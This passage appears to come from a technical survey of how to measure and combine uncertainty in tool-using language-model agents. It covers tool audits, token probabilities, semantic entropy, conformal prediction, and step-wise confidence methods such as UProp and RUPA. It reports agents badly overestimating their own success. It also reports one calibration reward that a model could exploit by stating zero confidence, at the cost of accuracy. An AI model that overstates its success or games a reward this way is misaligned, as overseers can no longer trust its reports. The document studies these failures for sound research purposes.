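Here the distribution is Beta(48, 4), with a mean of 48/52 = 0.92 and a middle 95% that runs from 0.838 to 0.978. This uncertainty matters little for a single call but compounds over a chain. An agent that needs ten correct results in a row has a 17% chance of getting them at the lower end of the range and an 80% chance at the upper end. Ten times as many checks with the same share correct (470 of 500) would narrow the range to about 0.92 to 0.96.

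Even if an audit finds no errors in 100 checks, an error rate near 3% is still just about compatible with the evidence. With an error rate of e, all 100 checks would pass with probability (1 − e)^100, which is 5% when e is 2.95%. By the same calculation, an agent that makes 100 calls at this rate and can't repair a mistake will finish without an error only 5% of the time.

That figure is at the pessimistic end of the range. Averaging over the error rates still plausible under the uniform prior gives a 101/201, or about 50%, chance that the next 100 calls are all correct. To be 95% confident that a 100-call chain has at least a 90% chance of finishing without an error, the developer would need about 2,840 error-free checks.

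The developer also needs a source of correct answers other than the tool. A log that marks a call correct whenever it returns no error message would count the truncated revenue file as a success.

An audit describes the service only as it was at the time of the audit. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained search agents with two different search services. An agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 35% of a set of factual questions with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 76% with a commercial web search service. An estimate made with the first service would have been far too low for the second.

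One remedy is to give old checks less weight. If the developer counts each of the 50 checks as half a check, the result is Beta(24.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.055 instead of 0.037. The right reduction depends on how fast the service changes, which the developer has to guess.

Reliability also depends on the query. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; current version covers runs from August 2026) tested four models with web search on two sets of questions. GPT-5 answered 91% correctly when the facts were fixed, such as who ran a company in a given year, and 71% when the facts had changed since the models' training. Kale warns that the sets aren't directly comparable, and GPT-5 could answer most of the fixed-fact questions without searching. Still, a developer who audited only fixed-fact questions would overestimate how reliable search is on recent events. The answers to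 the changed-fact questions could be found online, since GPT-5 scored 91% on them with a separate pipeline built on Google search.

### Five signals from the model

| Signal | What it measures | Cost | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write this exact text | Almost nothing, but many commercial models don't disclose them | Whether the doubt is about the wording or the facts |
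| Agreement among samples | How often repeated attempts give the same answer | One more generation per sample | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated attempts spread over different meanings | The same, plus a method for grouping answers by meaning | The same mistakes |
| Stated confidence | The number a model gives when asked | A few words of output | Often, any difference between right and wrong answers |
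| Probe | What a small classifier can read from the model's internal activations | Access to the activations, and labelled examples for training | Anything that leaves no trace in the activations |

Token probabilities have to be combined into one number, and the result depends on the method. Suppose a model writes a tool call of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). It gives 18 of them a probability of almost 1, one of them 0.9, and the first digit of a date 0.6. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole call, about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The average per token (the geometric mean) is 0.97, which hides the doubtful digit. A third method is to take the lowest single probability, which is 0.6.

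Suppose the model samples the call ten times. Seven of the calls have the same meaning, two share a second meaning, and one has a third. The agreement is 0.7 and the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Calls that differ only in the order of their arguments should count as having the same meaning.

Stated confidence is the only one of these signals that needs neither extra samples nor access to the model's internals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models stated close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, and that the entropy of their token probabilities was a much better guide to correctness. By contrast, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities, and treats the stated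 number as one noisy observation. That treatment seems right, so the number needs to be checked against how often the model's answers are correct before anyone uses it as a probability.

Before a model starts to answer, its activations can contain information about its chances of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether a model would solve mathematics and coding problems.

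### Which signals separate right calls from wrong ones?

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared eight measures of uncertainty on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models write correct tool calls. A typical request is to play songs by two artists for 20 and 15 minutes, which takes two calls to the same function. The 1,000 main requests varied in how many functions the model could choose from and how many calls it had to make. Another 240 offered only a function that couldn't do the job, so the right response was to make no call.

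The test covered eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. A call counted as correct if its parsed structure matched the reference answer. The table shows average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Measure | Extra samples | Main requests | With unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Lowest token probability | 0 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
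| Average per token | 0 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | 10 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, by counting samples | 10 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 10 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether the call is right | 10 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The simplest measure did best, though the margins are small compared with a typical standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 for a single model. Sampling adds little because tool calls leave a model few choices. Tool calls had an average token probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for ordinary factual questions, and ten samples formed an average of 3.4 distinct groups instead of 6.4. In one wrong call, Qwen2.5-7B added a year that the reference answer didn't contain. Every sample repeated the mistake, so the only sign of it was a slightly lower probability on a few tokens.

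Ye and colleagues then adapted the measures to tool calls. Treating calls with reordered arguments as equal raised semantic entropy's score from 0.72 to 0.74. Scoring only the tokens that decide the function, its arguments and their values raised the whole-call probability's score from 0.76 to 0.78, but the gain was not statistically reliable across models. With 30 samples, or with more random sampling, semantic entropy roughly matched the whole-call probability on the main requests but required many times the computation.

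The per-token average was far too high, as the 20-token example suggests. The whole-call probability was too low, and the lowest token probability was the best calibrated. Calibration matters less if a developer only wants to hold back the most doubtful calls, because that depends on how the probabilities rank the calls.

On the hardest group of requests, where models had to choose among functions and make several calls, holding back the most doubtful 30% raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 calls, 21 would be wrong, and holding back 30 would stop about 11 of those along with 19 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong call would do.

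The benchmark tests single requests and returns no tool results. It therefore shows how well a model's confidence predicts that its request is correct, but not whether the tool's answer would be correct.

### How tools change confidence

Xuan and colleagues asked whether using a tool makes a model more confident when it is wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a prompt to use one, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

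| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A search nearly always returns something, and the model treats finding text as support for its answer. Broken code often produces an error message, so more of its faults are loud, in the terms used here.

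The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the pilot tested only one small model and used factual questions for search but mathematics questions for code. Confidence on the mathematics questions was also near its maximum without a tool, so it had little room to rise. Even the lower confidence was far too high, averaging 0.87 on answers that were all wrong, and the trained code agent had a calibration error of about 0.69 on both AIME sets.

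Kale's experiment supports the finding for search in larger models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 783 fixed-fact questions with and without search. Search raised the accuracy of all four, with Haiku going from 41% to 75%, but worsened their calibration because their confidence rose too much.

Training can improve calibration, but some rewards also reduce accuracy. One reward that Xuan and colleagues tested gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn nothing, so a model can avoid any penalty for wrong answers by reporting zero confidence. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the 3B model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.09, but also cut its accuracy from 43% to 22%. The reward that Xuan and colleagues designed gives every right answer at least one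 point and every wrong answer at most zero. With that reward, accuracy was 46%, but the calibration error fell only to 0.30.

### Can agents predict their own success?

A developer may care more about whether the agent will finish the job than about any one answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can predict this, using 100 software tasks and three models from around the end of 2025. A separate instance of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished patch. This second instance could read the code but not run it.

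| Model | Actual success (%) | Predicted after the attempt (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too optimistic, and seeing the patch didn't help them tell good patches from bad ones. With 100 tasks, the intervals on these AUROC values are about 0.25 wide, so chance could explain the differences between columns, but not the overconfidence, which is much too large.

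Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging correctness lowered its estimates. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line fix that added a field to a list an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it found that a later function dropped the field, and the patch did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches alike. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates reduced their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while bug-hunting reduced it only to 0.30. The rescaled estimates are right on average but still give little help in choosing which patch to check.

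Doubts during the attempt were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The estimate fell almost as much in runs that failed as in runs that succeeded.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different trend in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on a related set of software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which way confidence tends to move, but neither found that estimates reliably improve as a model works through a task.

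Barkan and colleagues also offered models a dollar for each coding task they solved and charged them a dollar for each one they accepted and failed. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but they did badly because those estimates were too high.

Stated confidence is a better guide to accuracy in web research than in writing patches. In *BrowseConf* (2025), agents that stated 90 to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time, but accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the average above 95%. The difference may be because an agent can often tell that a search found nothing useful, while a wrong patch looks much like a right one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' confidence is useful for ranking, but not as a probability until it is recalibrated against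 outcomes.

The number of steps already taken can explain some of a model's apparent ability to predict whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. On recorded runs of simulated household tasks, a text game and an online shop, AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 respectively. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Successful runs tend to end early, so reaching a late step is a sign of likely failure regardless of the model's stated probability.

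After Hathidara statistically removed the effect of those two factors, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it contained information beyond them. In live runs of the household tasks, that information was mostly about which tasks the agent would fail. The confidence was less useful for distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

### A guarantee that depends on the order of cases

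Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems, because its coverage guarantee holds even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated. In the parcel example above, the cut-off was the 90th smallest of the scores for 99 past parcels. A new parcel adds a hundredth score. If the parcels come in random order from the same mix, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set of likely days contains the right one.

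The argument uses only the ranks, so the quality of the probabilities doesn't matter. But it requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 cases must not change how probable they are. Steps that depend on earlier results don't meet this requirement.

Suppose the sets contain the right day for 95% of first lookups, but for only 55% of lookups that follow a failed one. If seven in eight past cases were first lookups, average coverage is the guaranteed 90% (0.875 × 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.55 = 0.90). In a run that has gone wrong, half the lookups may follow a failed one, which would lower coverage to 75%. Kale's results show a similar drop on the fixed-fact questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78% of the time when it searched once and 35% when it searched twice. Harder questions probably led to more searches, but the guarantee fails whatever causes the drop.

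Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points to versions of conformal prediction designed for sequences. One of these, by Gibbs and Candès, widens the prediction sets after one misses the truth and narrows them after one contains it, which keeps the long-run miss rate on target without assuming exchangeability. But the method requires feedback soon after each call on whether the set contained the truth, and the agent doesn't get that feedback after a silent fault.

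### Certainty about a false result

None of the five signals from the model can distinguish between situations that give it the same context. Suppose the file reader returns the same text whether the revenue file ends there or continues for another 500 rows. The model's context is identical in both cases. Its token probabilities, the spread of its samples, its stated confidence and its activations all depend on that context, so they cannot show whether the file is complete or truncated.

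The signals can help when a false result conflicts with information the model already has. The classifier that Yang and colleagues trained could detect corrupted arithmetic results, probably because the models could mostly do the arithmetic themselves. Missing rows create no such conflict. Training on outcomes could teach a model that this file reader often returns incomplete files, but that would be an estimate of the tool's reliability, which an audit can provide more directly.

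Mao notes that a misleading result can make the model look more certain at the next step, because clear text is easy to build on. Suppose the model is 99% sure that it has read a result correctly and, in an audit, the tool was right 92% of the time. If tool errors and misreadings are independent, the chance that both the result and the reading are right is about 91%. Raising the model's certainty to 99.9% raises that chance only to about 92%.

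## Can step-by-step confidence be combined into confidence in the whole run?

Multiplying the tool's 92% by the model's 99% gave the right answer only because we assumed that tool errors and misreadings were independent. In a long run, the errors at every step would have to be independent, and they usually aren't, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated at each step and still give a badly wrong figure for the whole run.

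### Why the product fails

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes two steps, which both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always states a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds with probability 0.5 because a single toss decides both steps. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each step still succeeds half the time and the product is still 0.25, but the run can never succeed.

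For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the size of the mistake depends on the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The two coin cases have ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, so the product of 0.81 is too low. At this accuracy, the product can be at most 0.01 too high, because each step fails in only 10% of runs and both must therefore succeed together in at least 80%. It can be up to 0.09 too low, because each step succeeds in 90% of runs and both can succeed together in at most that many.

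The lower limit holds for any number of steps, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of each step's chance of error. Twenty steps with a 1% chance of error each will all succeed at least 80% of the time, however the errors are related. With a 5% chance each, the sum reaches 100% and the lower limit falls to zero.

With three steps, even knowing each step's chance of success and the correlation between each pair isn't enough to calculate the chance that all three succeed. Suppose two fair coins decide the first two steps, with heads meaning success, and the third step succeeds when the coins match. Each step succeeds half the time, no pair is correlated, and the product of the three probabilities is 1/8. But all three succeed in 1/4 of runs, because the coins match whenever the first two steps succeed. If the third step instead succeeds when the coins differ, the pairs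 are still uncorrelated, but the three steps never all succeed.

A more common cause of dependence between steps is that some tasks are harder than others. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, an agent that can't tell them apart and always says 99% is calibrated at each step. Multiplying its confidence over 100 steps gives 37%, but 53% of runs get every step right. If the agent could recognise the easy tasks and state 99.9% for those and 98.1% for the hard ones, multiplying would give the right figure for each kind of task.

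### An exact rule, and what it assumes

There is a way to multiply that is always correct. It uses the hazard λ_t, the probability that step t goes wrong given that all earlier steps went right:

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

where R is the probability that all T steps go right. In the example with two 90% steps, the second step has a hazard of 0.05 instead of 0.10, and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Hazards are hard to estimate because only runs without an earlier error provide data. If the hazard is 10% at every step, about 135 of 1,000 recorded runs have no error before step 20, and about six have none before step 50. During a run, the agent also can't detect whether a silent fault has already occurred, since such a fault leaves no sign.

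Lin and colleagues also give a bound on how wrong the simple product can be. Let p_k be the overall share of runs in which step k succeeds, q_k = 1 − λ_k the share among runs that are clean so far, and R_{k−1} the probability that every step before k succeeded. Then

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ Σ |q_k − p_k|, summed over k = 2, …, T,

and each gap is

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

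Here ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and success at all the steps before it. For the two 90% steps, the calculated gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.05, while the product's actual error is 0.045.

The bound becomes useless over long runs. Its last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so even a weak correlation late in a run adds a lot to the bound. For 20 steps with a 10% hazard, the bound is about eight times the correlation. The probability of a clean run is only 0.12 in this case, so the bound is already too loose to help at a correlation of 0.05, where it is 0.40. At a correlation of 0.13 it exceeds 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

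All of these formulas give the probability that no step goes wrong. That equals the probability of success only if no error is ever repaired. Lin and colleagues assume this both for the bound and for their proof that calibration doesn't carry over from steps to runs. When errors can be repaired, the two probabilities can differ greatly. In the earlier model with a 1% chance of error and a 10% chance of repair per step, 91% of runs have no unrepaired error at step 100, but only 37% have never had an error.

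We could avoid the assumption by counting a step as right whenever the run can still succeed after it. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are right, with or without repair. The second coin case also disappears, because a first step that makes failure certain now counts as wrong. But nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed, and estimating that is the problem we started with.

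Another method that allows for repair treats the run as moving between a few states, such as "on track" and "in error", until it ends in success or failure. Lin and colleagues describe a version by Tran-Truong and Le (2026). Suppose that at each step a run on track has a 5% chance of finishing successfully and a 1% chance of an error. A run in error has a 10% chance of repair and a 5% chance of ending in failure. The probabilities of eventual success from the two states satisfy

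r_on = 0.05 + 0.94 r_on + 0.01 r_err
r_err = 0.10 r_on + 0.85 r_err,

which gives r_on = 0.94 and r_err = 0.63. Without repair, r_on would be 0.83. The method needs recorded runs in which somebody has labelled the states, and it assumes that the chance of repair doesn't depend on how old the error is.

### How large are the errors in practice?

The product can also be wrong because the step confidences are wrong. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of steps but reports 98% confidence in each. Over 20 independent steps, that three-point error leads it to predict a 67% chance of success when the true chance is 36%. Overconfidence like this can be partly offset when steps tend to succeed or fail together, because that makes the product too low.

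Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. Each chain used either school mathematics or trivia, and they asked its questions either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination. On individual questions, the model stated 90 to 98% confidence but was right 73 to 79% of the time. Multiplying the four stated confidences gave a predicted success rate of 65 to 91%, depending on the combination, but only 29 to 42% of chains succeeded.

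Nearly all of this error came from overconfidence. For mathematics questions in one conversation, the stated confidences multiplied to 0.84 and the true accuracies to 0.37, while 42% of chains succeeded. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, and ignoring dependence lowered it by 5. A simple statistical model that predicted success from summaries of the four confidences, such as their average and minimum, removed most of the error without any information about dependence.

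That combination was also the only one of the four whose errors were measurably correlated, and the correlation was weak (0.089, 95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). The researchers did not correct for testing four combinations, and they call the result a hypothesis. The questions were also unrelated, with no answer feeding into a later question, so they are a poor test of dependence.

A more realistic test used agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a hand-coded planner that plans how to finish the task from the agent's current position, and a step counted as right if it didn't make this remaining plan longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step accuracies over the first 20 steps was 49%, while 62% of runs had no errors. Over all 50 steps, the product was 14%, while 27% of runs had no errors. The product was too low by 13 points in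 both cases, but the bound on its error grew from 23 to 76 points.

Some of this dependence exists because some games are harder than others. Lin and colleagues therefore had the agent play each game several times and measured the correlation within games. The correlation fell from 0.079 to 0.035, with an interval that barely excludes zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.021, with an interval that includes zero. Under stricter definitions of a right step, such as requiring progress, the correlations within games were between 0.18 and 0.40. These results give some evidence that errors lead to more errors, but its strength depends heavily on what counts as an error.

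In the same runs, agents often undid the damage from an error, contrary to the no-repair assumption. After the first error, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of runs. Even so, only 10% of Qwen runs and 8% of Llama runs with an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps lost on repairs, though harder games probably also contributed, since they produce more errors and more failures.

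### Doubt inherited from earlier decisions

Some methods combine doubts without multiplying them. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the entropy of each decision into a part of its own and a part inherited from earlier decisions. If x is the task and y_t the decision at step t,

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x) + I(y_t; y_1, …, y_{t−1} | x).

The last term is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces the entropy of the current one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two databases, and then always writes one query for the first database and a different one for the second. Once it has chosen a database, the query has no entropy, so a method that measures only the current step would give an uncertainty of zero. Across runs, the query has 1 bit of entropy, all of which comes from the choice of database.

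Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it by sampling:

1. The model writes ten candidate decisions for the current step.
2. The method picks one at random, the agent carries it out, and both move to the next step.
3. This continues until the agent gives its final answer. The whole process is repeated ten times.
4. At each step, the entropy of the candidates gives the decision's own part. The inherited part depends on how much the wording of earlier candidates differed from that of the ones picked.
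5. The method adds the two parts over all steps, adjusts for the length of the run, and averages over the ten runs.

Only the chosen candidates lead to tool calls, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the run's length. The agent still has to do the whole task ten times, which would be unacceptable if the task involved sending messages or deleting files.

The estimate is also cruder than the theory behind it. In the final formula for the inherited part, the probabilities of the current decision cancel out, so the result depends only on the variety among earlier candidates. If the agent wrote the same query for both databases, the query would inherit no uncertainty, but the estimate wouldn't change.

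Duan and colleagues also claim that the total converges to the entropy of the whole run. That can't be right in general, because the decisions' own parts already add up to that entropy, by the chain rule. In the database example, the run has 1 bit of entropy, from the choice of database, and adding the inherited part brings the total to 2 bits. The total is better understood as a score that gives extra weight to early choices.

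More importantly for tool results, UProp assumes that the agent's decisions determine what the tools return. Duan and colleagues therefore leave the results out of their formulas, so the formulas don't account for noise in the tool itself, such as a search service that sometimes returns an old page and sometimes a new one for the same query. Like other sampling methods, UProp also misses a fault that affects every run in the same way.

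Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on Linux tasks (AgentBench-OS) and on questions that need several Wikipedia searches (StrategyQA). They compared it with seven measures designed for single answers, which they averaged over the steps of a run, and they report AUROC gains of 2.3 to 11% (percentage points). The smallest gain is over the best of the seven measures and the largest is over the worst. The fair comparison is with the best alternative, ordinary entropy. UProp averaged 0.771 against entropy's 0.748 on the Linux tasks, a gain of 2.3 points, and 0.628 against 0.593 on StrategyQA, a gain of 3.5 points. On each benchmark, ordinary entropy did slightly better than UProp for one of the five models.

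Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's score on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. This drop may overstate how much the inherited part matters, because the reduced version did worse than ordinary averaged entropy for four of the five models. Compared with ordinary entropy, full UProp scored between 5.4 points higher (Gemma-2-27B) and 0.3 points lower (Qwen2.5-72B).

### Giving some steps more weight

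Averaging doubt across steps gives a side check the same weight as the calculation of the final figure. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), from 2025, uses a weighted sum, Σ w_t u_t, where u_t is the doubt at step t and w_t is a learned weight for how critical the step is. Suppose three steps have doubts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.27. If the doubtful step is critical and has a weight of 0.7, and the other two have 0.15 each, the score is 0.45. If it is a side check with a weight of 0.1, and the other two have 0.45 each, the score is 0.15. According to Duan and colleagues, learning the weights requires runs with known outcomes from the domain where the method will be used.

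Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Sequence to Structure* that weighting the steps in a sequence still doesn't capture which steps depend on which. Their method, RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), represents a run as a graph. Each instruction, thought, tool call and result is a node, and links connect each step to the earlier ones it seems to depend on. The seven kinds of link include repeating an earlier action, extending earlier reasoning and reacting to an error.

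Each link has a strength, which is 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for a reaction to an error, and 0.35 for simply coming next. The strength shrinks by a fifth for every further step back. Suppose a step reacts to an error from three steps ago with a doubt of 0.9, and follows directly on a step with a doubt of 0.1. Leaving out the method's other adjustments, the weights are 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.544 and 0.35, and the step inherits

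(0.544 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1) / (0.544 + 0.35) = 0.59.

A method that considered only the previous step would pass on 0.1. RUPA then combines the inherited uncertainty with an average of all earlier scores, which gives older scores less weight, and adds the step's own entropy.

Unlike UProp, RUPA gives tool results their own uncertainty estimate, based on failed calls, empty responses and conflicting feedback. A silent fault usually produces none of these. RUPA also infers links between steps from similar wording and other surface cues, so a link doesn't show that one step really used another's result. By default, it looks for links only within a window of five, and uncertainty from before that window reaches the current step indirectly. In LongDS-Bench, the chain of dependence went back 11 requests on average.

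Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with SAUP, UProp and TRACER, a 2026 method that combines warning signs from the agent's interactions over the whole run. They tested six open models on customer service tasks (τ²-bench), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench-2) and general research questions (GAIA). The table gives the average AUROC across the three benchmarks.

| Model | Entropy | Probability of the text | SAUP | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
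|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

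RUPA has the best average for every model, beating the strongest alternative by 0.010 to 0.048. Another method did better in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, although the paper claims RUPA is the best on every benchmark. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577.

All the methods designed for agents did better on average than entropy, but the model mattered more than the method. Entropy alone scored 0.806 for Gemma-4-31B, while the best method for GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.577. Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. In a preliminary test on two parts of τ²-bench, random scores had AUROCs of 0.441 and 0.472, compared with the 0.5 expected from a very large sample.

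For MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA's score fell from 0.718 to 0.678 without the graph and to 0.681 with random links, which is evidence that the specific links matter. The estimates were also useful for choosing actions. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled several actions at each step and took the one RUPA scored lowest, it solved 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench-2 tasks, compared with 10.5% when choosing at random and 15.0% when using SAUP.

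Holistic Trajectory Calibration uses features of the whole run, from its overall course to its stability at individual steps, rather than modeling how doubt spreads. A simple model is trained to turn these features into a probability of success. Its developers tested the method with several models and agent programs on eight benchmarks, including domains that weren't in the training data. Lin and colleagues take the results as evidence that one score can be both well calibrated and good at ranking runs. They left the method out of their experiments because they would have had to test their own reconstruction of it.

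### Does the agent know more than the step count?

Neither Duan and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compare their methods with a score based only on the number of steps. This is a serious gap because Hathidara's results on step number showed that long runs often fail. A complicated score that rises with length may therefore look informative even if it mostly measures the number of steps.

At every step, Lin and colleagues asked the agent how likely it was to succeed in the end. They compared its answers with the predictions of a small statistical model that was given only the step number. The test uses the actual outcome of each run, so it doesn't assume that errors go unrepaired. Two language models answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps, and two smaller ones played ALFWorld.

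On ALFWorld, the step number predicted a run's outcome clearly better than the agent's forecasts did. The AUROCs were 0.755 and 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.768 and 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose forecasts tended to be more confident in runs that failed. The product of the step confidences also did much better than the forecasts, at 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama, but it partly reflects the step number because a product of numbers below one shrinks with every step.

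On HotpotQA, the agent's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did. For Qwen2.5-32B, the forecasts scored 0.591 and the step number 0.562, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was significant, partly because the runs were so short and similar in length that the step number did no better than chance. So whether an agent's stated confidence adds information beyond the step number depends on the task and the model.

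All four models were too confident late in their runs. Each gap below is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model | Task | Success (%) | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 65.7 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 71.7 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51.4 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 31.7 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

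The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap rose steadily from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth, partly because easy questions finish early. Runs of exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time. Runs that reached the sixth step succeeded 13% of the time, but the agent's forecast at that step was still 45%.

Pooling all the steps hides how the agent's confidence error changes during a run. Averaged over its 954 forecasts, Qwen2.5-32B was only about one percentage point too confident, because early underconfidence cancelled late overconfidence. Statistical recalibration on the pooled forecasts cut the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the agent was still 26 to 41 percentage points too confident from the fourth step on. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how overconfident or underconfident the agent was in each part of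 a run.

The ALFWorld agents' stated confidence in their individual actions was too low at every one of the 50 steps, and the shortfall was larger towards the end. The same agents' forecasts for the whole run were too high late on. A correction for one of these signals would therefore make the other worse if applied to it.

These results don't show how the strongest current models would behave on long tasks. The 50-step runs used only two small open models, and Gemini did only the short task. For Llama, the researchers discarded 3 of 16 batches of runs because the planner took too long.

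A fairly small number of runs with recorded outcomes can correct the overall level of a forecast. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and 200 improved it in nearly all. But more labels didn't help the forecasts distinguish successful runs from failed ones. For Llama on ALFWorld, recalibration reduced calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every forecast the same value, about 11%, which was the average success rate across all the forecasts.

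## When is a result worth checking, and can a checker find the mistake?

An agent that gives nearly every run an 11% chance of success may be well calibrated, but its forecasts don't tell anyone which results to check. That also depends on how much a mistake would cost and how likely a check is to catch it. Let p be the chance that a result is wrong, s the share of wrong results that the check catches, L the loss avoided by catching one, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

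p × s × L > c.

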